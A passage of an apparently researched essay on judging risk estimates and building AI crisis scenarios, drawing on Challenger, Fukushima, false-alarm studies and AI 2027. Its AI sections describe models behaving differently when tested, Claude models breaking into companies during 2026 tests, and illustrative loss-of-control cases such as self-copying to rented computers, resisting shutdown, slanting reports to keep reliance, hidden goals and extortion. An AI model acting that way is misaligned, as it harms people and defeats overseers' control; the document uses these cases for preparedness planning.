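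The record of earlier rockets offered little support for the managers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He accepted that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

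Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was about 0.025%. A loss within 25 flights was therefore almost 900 times more likely on the engineers' estimate than on the managers'. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

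Managers had stayed confident despite clear signs of trouble. On earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the O-rings, in one case to a third of their radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the designers had never intended the rings to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so the next flight could have suffered worse damage. Yet officials took each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe.

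Feynman found the same slow loosening of standards in the main engines, which worked perfectly on the Challenger flight. Under an earlier rule, a part could fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failure. For one set of turbine blades, the limit eventually became 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because cold weather would stiffen the O-rings. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers reversed the advice. People who needed the shuttle to fly were also deciding how safe it was, which put pressure on the estimates. Feynman's figures alone don't prove that this pressure caused the whole gap, and he left open whether NASA exaggerated for its own benefit or for outsiders. Some engineers were optimistic too. Those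 at the company that made the main engines put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300.

### The tsunami calculation at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 13 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, according to a reconstruction by its operator, TEPCO (2011). World Nuclear News reported in *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* that regulations had required the plant to prepare for only 5.7 metres. The disaster damaged all six outside power lines and 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

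TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that an earthquake off Fukushima like one that struck further north in 1896 could send much larger waves, of 8.4 to 15.7 metres, towards the company's plants. Japan Press Weekly (2011), a news service linked to the Japanese Communist Party, reported that TEPCO did not act on the result because it wanted to check its accuracy. The company gave the result to the nuclear regulator four days before the disaster.

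The tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the evidence went back much further. They point to a 1974 catalogue that listed a great tsunami near Sendai in the year 869 and cited 19 earlier studies of it. In 1993, an 11-metre flood poured over a 4.5-metre sea wall on the Japanese island of Okushiri. They also compare Fukushima Daiichi with the Onagawa plant, further up the same coast. Onagawa's operator had estimated a wave of 13.6 metres, and the plant survived the actual wave of about 13 metres with little damage. An adequate estimate was therefore possible with the knowledge of the time, at least for that stretch of coast.

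Japanese courts have disagreed about how much TEPCO should have known. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that the government's seismic assessment was scientifically credible and that executives could have foreseen a massive tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on negligence charges. Newsday reported that the court held that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable and doubted the assessment behind the 15.7-metre figure. Three months later the Tokyo High Court cancelled an order for former managers to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*.

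A criminal court needs much stronger evidence to punish someone than a company needs to take precautions. Suppose that watertight rooms for the generators had cost 1% of the loss they would prevent. They would have been worth building if TEPCO thought there was more than a 1% chance that its calculation was right and such a wave would come while the plant was running. The company's doubts were a good reason to check the result quickly, but it did not act on the calculation and left the generators exposed. The figure turned out to be accurate partly by luck, since TEPCO had assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.3 and the real one was 9.0.

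### Asbestos, CFCs and harm that appears late

Unlike the Challenger disaster, which was obvious at once, the harm from asbestos took decades to appear. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 case studies, dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm that asbestos dust did to workers. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The agency expected many thousands of Europeans to die over the next 50 years from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in the dust.

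Nobody seems to have made a mistaken calculation about asbestos like the managers' odds for the shuttle. The agency found that in most of its cases, misplaced certainty that there was no harm helped to delay action. This certainty is easy to maintain when a disease develops slowly. Suppose an illness appears 30 years after exposure, and a government bans the substance on the day doctors see the first case. People have been breathing it in for 30 years, and new cases will continue for another 30. The absence of patients during the first 30 years was almost no evidence that the substance was safe.

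People can sometimes predict harm that appears late, as they did with CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, before anyone had measured the harm, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They acted faster than they had on asbestos, but the agency still expected some thousands of extra skin cancers.

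The agency also suggests that warnings like these fail because prevention usually has immediate costs for people who are easy to identify, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and falls on people who are harder to identify. It concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

### What a collection of disasters can prove

A collection of disasters can show what kinds of mistake people make, but not how often they make them, because it leaves out the technologies that were managed well. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covered only cases in which people had ignored early warnings. For the second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) explains that the editors and their advisers chose the topics and recruited authors who had already studied them extensively. Such authors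 know their subjects well, but people who have spent years on a hazard may be slow to conclude that it was never serious.

Another problem with working backwards from a disaster is that an investigator can nearly always find someone who predicted it. Suppose there were 20 disasters and one correct warning of each. Those 20 warnings would be half of the total if people had issued 40, but only 1% if they had issued 2,000, and the 20 case studies would read the same either way. To learn how much to trust a warning, a researcher has to start with a set of warnings and find out what happened after each one.

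In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur judged 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. Their subjects included fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and the contraceptive pill. He then looked for features, visible from the start, that separated the true warnings from the false ones. These included who first raised the alarm, how biased its main promoters were and how the media covered it. He believes such features help people make informed, though not certain, judgements about new warnings.

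Mazur takes the harm from false alarms seriously. They waste money, frighten people needlessly, and make regulators less credible, so that the next warning is harder to deal with even if it is true. His method suits the question better than a collection of disasters does, but 31 cases are few, and all concern health. A feature that identified true warnings about food additives might not identify true warnings about computer systems.

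### The dispute over 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency knew its first volume was one-sided. While preparing it, the editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but no suitable examples emerged. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner describe a more thorough search. They reviewed the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, including Mazur's.

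Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The term "high confidence" comes from a scale used in climate science, on which it begins at 67%. Most of the 88 cases failed one condition or the other, and they sorted these cases into five groups.

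| Group | Why it was not a false alarm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risks | Evidence supported the danger | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| "The jury is still out" | Evidence was uncertain or disputed | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarms | Regulators took no action | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism |
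| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at only some of the dangers | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-offs | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |

Real risks made up about a third of the cases, and unresolved ones made up another third. Only four cases met both conditions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more corn because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest, but the disease did far less damage than the year before. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. American regulators were also slow to approve irradiated food, although the evidence showed it was safe to eat.

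The fourth case was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. A few officials seem to have discussed this during a break in a meeting, and they rejected it because distribution would take too long.

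Hansen and Tickner say that, even in hindsight, the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong. If the flu had returned, it could have killed millions. A false alarm doesn't prove that a decision was bad, just as insuring a house that never burns down isn't a mistake. But the adviser's proposal would have cost much less if the danger turned out not to be real, and officials barely considered it.

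Hansen and Tickner's count does not support their conclusion that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. Only four of the 88 cases, less than 5%, were false alarms, but about a third were still unresolved. Among just the four false alarms and the roughly 30 real risks, about one in eight was a false alarm. The definition also leaves out alarms that did harm without any action by a regulator. For example, many British parents refused the MMR vaccine for their children, although the authorities kept recommending it. It is also hard to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

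However, many of the 88 cases came from writers trying to show that governments overreact. These writers had a strong reason to choose convincing examples, yet about a third of the cases turned out to involve real risks.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputes even that. He was responding to an earlier version of the study, which also found four false alarms among 88 cases. He welcomes the attempt to count false alarms but argues that the criteria label many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody has demonstrated any harm. To be safe, regulators often assume the worst plausible value for a danger, and Cox says the study treated such values as true and some statistical associations as proven causes. In one case, he says, it counted the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. A method like this could classify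 a non-existent risk as real, which may be why the study found so few false alarms.

If Cox is right, some of the risks classed as "real" should be classed as unknown, but not automatically as false alarms. There would then be at least four false alarms, and nobody could say how many more. A planner therefore can't use the record of past warnings to assume that a new one is probably true or to dismiss it as probably false.

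### Why a success can look like a false alarm

Some warnings are hard to classify because people acted on them. In the 1990s, many computer programs had the Y2K problem: they stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong when the date came, and many people decided that the warning had been a false alarm.

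Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less to prepare and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the work reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for everyone. Engineers could confirm that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching programs fail. In Sheffield, England, an uncorrected hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. People still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary.

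The better a precaution works, the less people learn from the absence of a disaster about whether the danger was real. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it will certainly cause a disaster unless people prepare, and preparation prevents the disaster nine times out of ten. If people prepare and no disaster happens, the probability that the danger was real falls only to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1), or about 47%. If nobody had prepared, the absence of a disaster would have proved that there was no danger.

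Biologists faced this difficulty after acting early on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments. One fear was that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Some experiments would require bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

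The epidemics that some had feared never occurred. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 appeal but came to regard the alarm as an overreaction. The best evidence for his view is that after the rules were loosened, scientists did the same kinds of experiment on a far larger scale and with fewer precautions, and the feared harm still did not appear. This suggests that the original danger was small, although nobody could have been confident of that in 1975. Because the rules were easy to relax, the early caution held back research less than a permanent ban would have, and it let researchers find out whether they had needed it.

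### Applying the record to AI

These cases give planners reasons to question the estimates they receive, but they don't give a probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, because the failure rate of rockets is not evidence about the failure rate of AI systems. A large safety margin is not reassuring if the model of the danger may have left something out, as happened at Bikini. A larger margin would not have protected the companies that Claude models broke into during the 2026 tests either, because the testers had wrongly assumed that the models were offline.

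The Challenger disaster suggests that planners should ask several people for the same estimate, including staff who work directly on a model and outsiders who gain nothing from its release. If the answers differ by a factor of 1,000, planners should find out why before averaging them. Fukushima is a reason to set a deadline for telling a regulator about an alarming internal result, even if the company is still checking it. A few years without visible damage would be weak evidence of safety from harms that build up slowly, such as people losing the ability to do work they have handed to AI.

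Some warnings about AI have also been doubtful. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generated text, because it feared people would use it for deception and spam. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay did little harm, and much more capable systems are now in everyday use. But Mazur's point about credibility applies, because people who remember GPT-2 may be less likely to believe the next warning.

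The comparison with past technologies fails in several ways. Feynman had records of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, but nobody has a comparable record for loss of control. A person misusing AI may look for the weakest safeguard, and so may an AI system pursuing a goal of its own, whereas a tsunami does not search for the lowest part of a sea wall. People also survived these past disasters and could learn from them, which is not guaranteed with AI. In other respects AI is easier to manage. If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within hours, whereas asbestos stays in the walls of buildings for decades. The company can also repeat a test thousands of times, which nobody could do with a hydrogen bomb.

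The biologists at Asilomar could relax their rules as evidence from repeated testing accumulated, because bacteria behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. Some AI models can already recognise a test and may behave differently during one, so repeated testing provides weaker evidence about them.

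## Choosing a set of scenarios

From 2005 until just before the Covid-19 pandemic, British risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. Officials planned for it with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the most challenging version of a risk that is still plausible. In the 2019 version, influenza made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. The scenario for any other new infectious disease had 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths, because the health department had modelled it on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Nobody had written a scenario in which a disease other than influenza became a pandemic. By June 2023, official figures showed more than 225,000 UK deaths involving Covid-19.

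Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials' main mistake was to assume that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading, so they planned only to cope with the sick and the dead. They did not underestimate how many people might die, since their influenza scenario had far more deaths than Covid-19 caused. When Covid-19 arrived, the UK had no testing and contact tracing system that it could expand quickly, and the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

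The expert committee that advised on the scenario for other diseases thought an outbreak like SARS was probable, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that, and officials still planned for 200 deaths. Hallett accepts that influenza was and still is the greatest risk, but she objects that one scenario stood for every pandemic. She recommends that governments assess a wider range of scenarios, covering different risks and different forms of each.

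A long list of scenarios can be almost as narrow as a single one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points to the 15 national planning scenarios that the United States drew up in the mid-2000s, which officials used to work out what the country needed to be able to do in an emergency. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism. If a planner counts the scenarios in which a measure helps, a measure that works only against terrorists scores 12 out of 15, and one that works only against everything else scores 3, however common floods and epidemics are. The scenarios also stayed the same for years while the threats changed.

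### The decision, its owner and the time horizon

A set of scenarios is easier to judge if it serves a particular decision. Suppose a government is deciding whether to set up a permanent emergency team that could find a runaway AI system and shut it down. The decision belongs to whoever can approve the team's budget and legal powers, perhaps an interior minister. A planner who starts with a broad topic such as "the future of AI" will collect interesting possibilities but have no way to tell which ones matter.

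Published sets of scenarios can't be this specific. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five broad scenarios for every department to use, and suggests that each policy team ask what each one would mean for its area. The minister's staff could start from those five, but would still have to work out who would detect a runaway system in each and who would have the authority to stop it.

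The right time horizon depends on the measure. If the emergency team needs two years to recruit staff and obtain legal powers, scenarios that end next year are useless for judging it. Scenarios set in 2050 are not much better, because almost anything could be true of AI by then. Five years would be reasonable for this decision. The UK and OECD sets both describe 2030, which was far enough away when work on them began but is now close for any measure that takes years to build.

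### Listing the uncertainties and choosing the axes

The planners then list what they don't know about the period and shorten the list. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did this for *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers. It began with 25 uncertainties that could change a major decision about AI and kept nine, aiming for each to add something the others did not. It dropped uncertainties that mattered mainly as causes of another one on the list, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. It also dropped some that were mainly consequences, such as job losses.

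Planners should also leave anything the decision-maker controls out of the scenarios. The Government Office for Science leaves British government policy out of its scenarios because if a scenario already included a successful British response, nobody could use it to test whether a proposed response would succeed.

Each remaining uncertainty becomes an axis with two or more possible outcomes. The simplest design has two axes and four scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses the pace of AI progress and workers' readiness for it as its axes. In Supercharged Progress, the scenario with fast progress and ready workers, companies reorganise around AI and the economy booms.

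Two axes are easy to draw and explain, but they have to be the right two, unlike those in Pierre Wack's failed French exercise at Shell. A quick check is whether the decision would change between one end of an axis and the other. For the emergency team, whether dangerous AI systems run in a few large data centres or on thousands of private machines matters much more than whether AI raises economic growth by one percentage point or three.

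Axes also need definitions that two people would apply in the same way. "AI speeds up research", for example, is too vague. The Centre for Future Generations uses a more precise definition, that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

### Combining the outcomes and discarding the impossible

With two outcomes per axis, *n* axes give 2ⁿ combinations. Three axes give eight, and the nine that the Centre for Future Generations kept give 512, which is too many to write or read. The usual way to reduce the number is morphological analysis, which involves finding pairs of outcomes that cannot occur together and deleting every combination that contains such a pair.

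This works very quickly. Once two of nine outcomes are fixed, the other seven can still vary in 2⁷ ways, so rejecting a single pair deletes 128 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations gives four examples of what it rejected:

- an all-out AI race between the United States and China without AI that can automate research, because neither government would then see AI as urgent enough;
- no automated research and no reliable method of aligning very capable systems, because alignment would matter less if AI stayed weaker;
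- powerful models that anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse of them;
- one developer at least a year ahead of all others while the American lead over China is under a year, unless an international agreement coordinates development.

Together these four rules cut the 512 combinations to 210. The staff used their judgement to sort these into about ten storylines, which they revised after comments from 20 outside experts. The first draft assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of the experts described a long standoff instead, so the Centre wrote both endings.

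Only some of these rules remove contradictions. The Centre says that scenarios with downloadable models but no misuse are not unlikely, and that it left them out because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The rule about a leading developer also removes more than it should. A year's lead over everyone contradicts an American lead of less than a year over China only if the leader is American. If the leader is Chinese, the Americans are not ahead and both can be true. A European government might well want to prepare for that future. Planners should record a reason for every deletion and distinguish impossible scenarios from those that are unlikely or less useful to them.

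The Government Office for Science used a similar process for its first set, which it developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Five axes gave 32 combinations, and checking each outcome against every other reduced them to 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Voting is quick, but a future that most experts find strange will probably lose, even if the government has neglected it.

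### Writing each scenario up

Each combination of outcomes needs an explanation of how the world got there. *The future of AI* begins each scenario with its assumptions, so a reader can reject an assumption without having to argue with the whole story. Plateau, for example, assumes that developers run out of good training data, that AI agents keep failing at long tasks, that businesses adopt AI slowly and that investors lose interest. The story then advances months at a time until a fictional company makes its last huge attempt to train a better model. In one ending, the attempt disappoints, and AI becomes cheap, useful and unremarkable. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards.

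The two endings are useful to a planner because they follow from the same early years but create very different needs. An emergency team would have little to do in the first and would be overwhelmed in the second, because nobody can recall a model once copies of it are on the internet.

### Comparing four published sets

The last two sets in the comparison come from RAND and the OECD. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews to describe eight futures for RAND. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the four OECD scenarios. None of the four sets gives probabilities for its scenarios.

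| Set | Axes | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Fast or gradual progress; centralised or decentralised development (a summary of the nine uncertainties) | Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off, each with two endings |
| Government Office for Science | Capability; distribution and access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off |
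| Pavel and colleagues | Centralised or decentralised development; who gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, Cold War 2, The Wild Frontier, The Corked Bottle, The New '90s, Authoritarian Advantage, The AGI Coup, Mushroom Cloud Computing |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Capability | Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues, Progress Accelerates, each with two variants |

The OECD set is the simplest and the easiest to compare with events. But it has only one main axis, so it does not distinguish a world in which three companies own the best systems from one in which everybody does. Its variants differ in which abilities AI has. In one, AI does well at computer tasks but remains clumsy in the physical world.

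The stall scenario is already out of date. It assumes that in 2030 the best systems can complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person four hours. According to figures from the evaluator METR, cited by the Government Office for Science, AI reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper. Progress could still stall, but from a higher level, so a planner who wants a stall scenario should rewrite it with current abilities. Plateau has a similar problem, because it assumes progress flattens by late 2026, when AI was in fact solving famous open problems in mathematics.

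The British set is the broadest. Each of its six uncertainties has a five-point scale, which allows 15,625 combinations, so its five scenarios are a very small sample of them. The most important gap is at the top of the capability scale. Take-Off, the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, also has weak security, poor cooperation between countries and AI systems with concealed goals. If a plan fails in Take-Off, a planner can't tell whether the speed of progress or the lack of safety caused the failure. A sixth scenario with equally rapid progress and well-controlled systems would help to separate the two.

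The Government Office for Science lists other limits of its scenarios. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, although law, public distrust or a shortage of computing power could prevent that. The set has no separate axis for effects such as loneliness and inequality. The 2026 update also shifted the set towards faster progress. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) included a future called AI Disappoints, whereas even the lowest capability score in the new set represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

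RAND's eight futures combine two levels of centralisation with four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or AGI development halts. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, so they include no future in which it proves technically infeasible. They chose the futures for their impact rather than their probability, and they acknowledge that interviewing mainly AI experts may have biased the set towards technical matters.

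These futures are hard to use for testing policy because the outcome axis fixes the result in advance. Suppose American officials want to know whether limits on chip exports would keep their country ahead. They can't find out from either The New '90s or Authoritarian Advantage, because the United States is ahead by definition in the first and behind by definition in the second. The futures are more useful for working backwards. Officials can start with an outcome they fear and check which of the assumptions listed under it are starting to come true.

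### Sampling by axes

Mengesha and colleagues use scenarios for a narrower purpose, to find out what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis. They consider four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Before collecting any scenarios, they choose three axes for each class, with two values per axis. They then look for one scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. If several fit, they choose the most severe.

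They select scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. If a team picks the eight most likely stories about loss of control, it may end up with eight versions of the same escape from the same kind of company, just as the American planners ended up with 12 kinds of terrorism. Sampling every combination makes the team look for stories it would not otherwise have thought of. A combination with no story is also informative, because either it is impossible or nobody has thought about it yet.

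For loss of control, the three axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have been building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). Mengesha and colleagues define these axes but don't list the eight scenarios, so the examples in the table are illustrations based on the definitions. The example in the first row builds on one they use elsewhere in the paper, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers.

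| Access | Harm | Self-improvement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Tangible | No | A company's unreleased model copies itself to rented computers and disables hospital systems while pursuing a task. |
| Concentrated | Tangible | Yes | A system that has taken over a company's research seizes its data centres and cuts power to a city to prevent a shutdown. |
| Concentrated | Intangible | No | The one model that a government uses for intelligence analysis slants its reports so that officials keep relying on it. |
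| Concentrated | Intangible | Yes | A company's AI designs successors with hidden goals, and the staff no longer understand the research well enough to notice. |
| Diffuse | Tangible | No | Copies of a downloadable agent spread across thousands of private machines and pay for their own computing by extortion. |
| Diffuse | Tangible | Yes | Self-improving systems in several countries compete for computing power and damage electricity and telephone networks. |
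| Diffuse | Intangible | No | Assistants used by millions of people push them towards the same false beliefs, though nobody designed them to. |
| Diffuse | Intangible | Yes | Companies and ministries hand more and more decisions to fast-improving systems until none of them can take the decisions back. |

Now the minister's staff can test the proposed emergency team. Suppose its main power is to order a company to switch off a model. That might be enough in the first row, if the team acts before the copies spread and the firm renting out the computers cooperates. In the second row, the company may no longer be able to obey. An order to one company does little in any of the diffuse scenarios. In the four with intangible harm, the team might never receive a call, because nothing has visibly broken. The staff have learned that the team would also need powers over the firms that rent out computers,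 and that someone else would have to watch for intangible harm.

A department without time for eight scenarios can use four and still cover every pairing of values on any two axes. The first, fourth, sixth and seventh rows of this table do that. With only these four, the department would miss effects that depend on all three axes at once.

Each added axis doubles the number of scenarios. These three axes leave out how much warning the government gets and whether the runaway system belongs to its own armed forces, and including both would take the set from eight scenarios to 32. Mengesha and colleagues used three axes for each class of threat, which should have produced 32 scenarios across the four classes. They report 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations probably stayed empty. They then rated response capabilities against the scenarios and tentatively found that the results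 varied about as much within a class as between classes. If that holds up, a government can learn more about what it will need from where a crisis falls on the axes than from whether it is labelled "cyber" or "loss of control".

### Whether dramatic scenarios crowd out nearer dangers

Choosing scenarios for variety and severity fills the set with catastrophes. Critics can reasonably worry that officials will spend their time on runaway superhuman systems and neglect fraud, faulty software and job losses. Britain's experience with influenza partly supports this worry, because the scenario with the most deaths dominated planning and the government neglected a disease that seemed minor by comparison. Hallett also says governments must avoid both "complacency and overreaction".

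However, official planning often excludes unfamiliar dangers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that seem likely to occur less than once in 100,000 years. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Pavel and colleagues quote, warned that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

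Including nearer dangers in the set answers much of the objection. In Slow Burn, the mildest of the British scenarios, hostile states still use AI agents to persuade voters, and young people depend on AI companions for friendship. The Government Office for Science added Augmented Growth, in which most things go fairly well, to balance risks with opportunities. A planner can also write a milder version of each catastrophe, keeping the same cause. The emergency team might spend most years helping companies whose AI agents have deleted records or broken into the wrong network. If the team would be useful for that work, preparing for the catastrophe has not taken money from present problems. If the team would sit idle in every scenario except the worst, the minister should know that before paying for it.

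### Whether the choice of axes decides the answer

Any choice of axes reflects a view about what matters. RAND's outcome axis tracks whether the United States or its adversaries gain power, which is natural for an American institute. A planner in Brazil or Kenya might care more about whether their country can get access to advanced AI at all, which RAND's axis hardly covers. Mengesha and colleagues prefer threats with a clear starting event or tangible harm, because these make it easier to say when a crisis has begun, so a slow decline in human influence over decades is likely to get less attention than an AI's escape on a particular day.

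They concede that the method makes bias "declared rather than absent", and that a different team would have drawn a different set. Declaring the axes is still an improvement on the American planning scenarios, because a critic can see which axis is missing and ask for it. Refusing to weight the scenarios does not make a set neutral either, because the most common kind of scenario then counts the most.

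A team can look for its own bias by comparing its scenarios with a set that someone else made. Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with the five British ones. Each of their scenarios could happen in at least two of the British worlds, but most did not fit Slow Burn, so a government can learn much more from their library about rapid progress than about a slowdown. They describe the check as a first pass, and they did the matching themselves.

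A harder test is to have a second group, with different views, choose its own axes and repeat the analysis. If both groups would fund the emergency team, the choice of axes made little difference to that decision. If only one would, the minister can ask which axis caused the disagreement and look for evidence about it. Repeating the analysis roughly doubles the work, so a small department may only be able to show its axes to a few people who disagree with it before writing any scenarios.

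## Writing one future in detail and judging how likely it is

A team can write one long scenario instead of several short ones, with dates and a cause for each event. This covers only one possible future, but the writers have to work out how each step leads to the next, and anyone can later check the dates. The best-known example for AI is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. They offered it as their best guess and said they were aiming for accuracy, so it is a forecast as well as a scenario, and readers can fairly ask how likely it is.

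### How *AI 2027* works

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. For *AI 2027*, his team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The scenario first ended in disaster, so they added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

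The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In 2025 its AI agents can order a meal but often bungle it. Its next model, Agent-1, is trained with about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4 and is especially good at helping with AI research. During 2026 AI takes over much of the company's coding, and China merges its AI projects into a national effort. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. Later models automate the rest of the coding and then the research itself, and by September Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any person. Staff find signs that it is working towards goals of its own.

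The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after a whistleblower goes to the press. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is worrying but inconclusive, and China is only about two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and has the company build models that people can understand better. Humanity survives, but a very small group holds enormous power.

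The committee's meeting is the most useful part of the story for a planner. A government can ask who would attend, what evidence they would need and whether they could legally order a company to stop. The answers are useful even if the story's dates are wrong.

### How the predictions have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo published a grading of their own work in February 2026, and the AI Futures Project published an update in August. The table combines the results of both.

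| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months among American companies |
| Chinese models about six months behind | About seven months |
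| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

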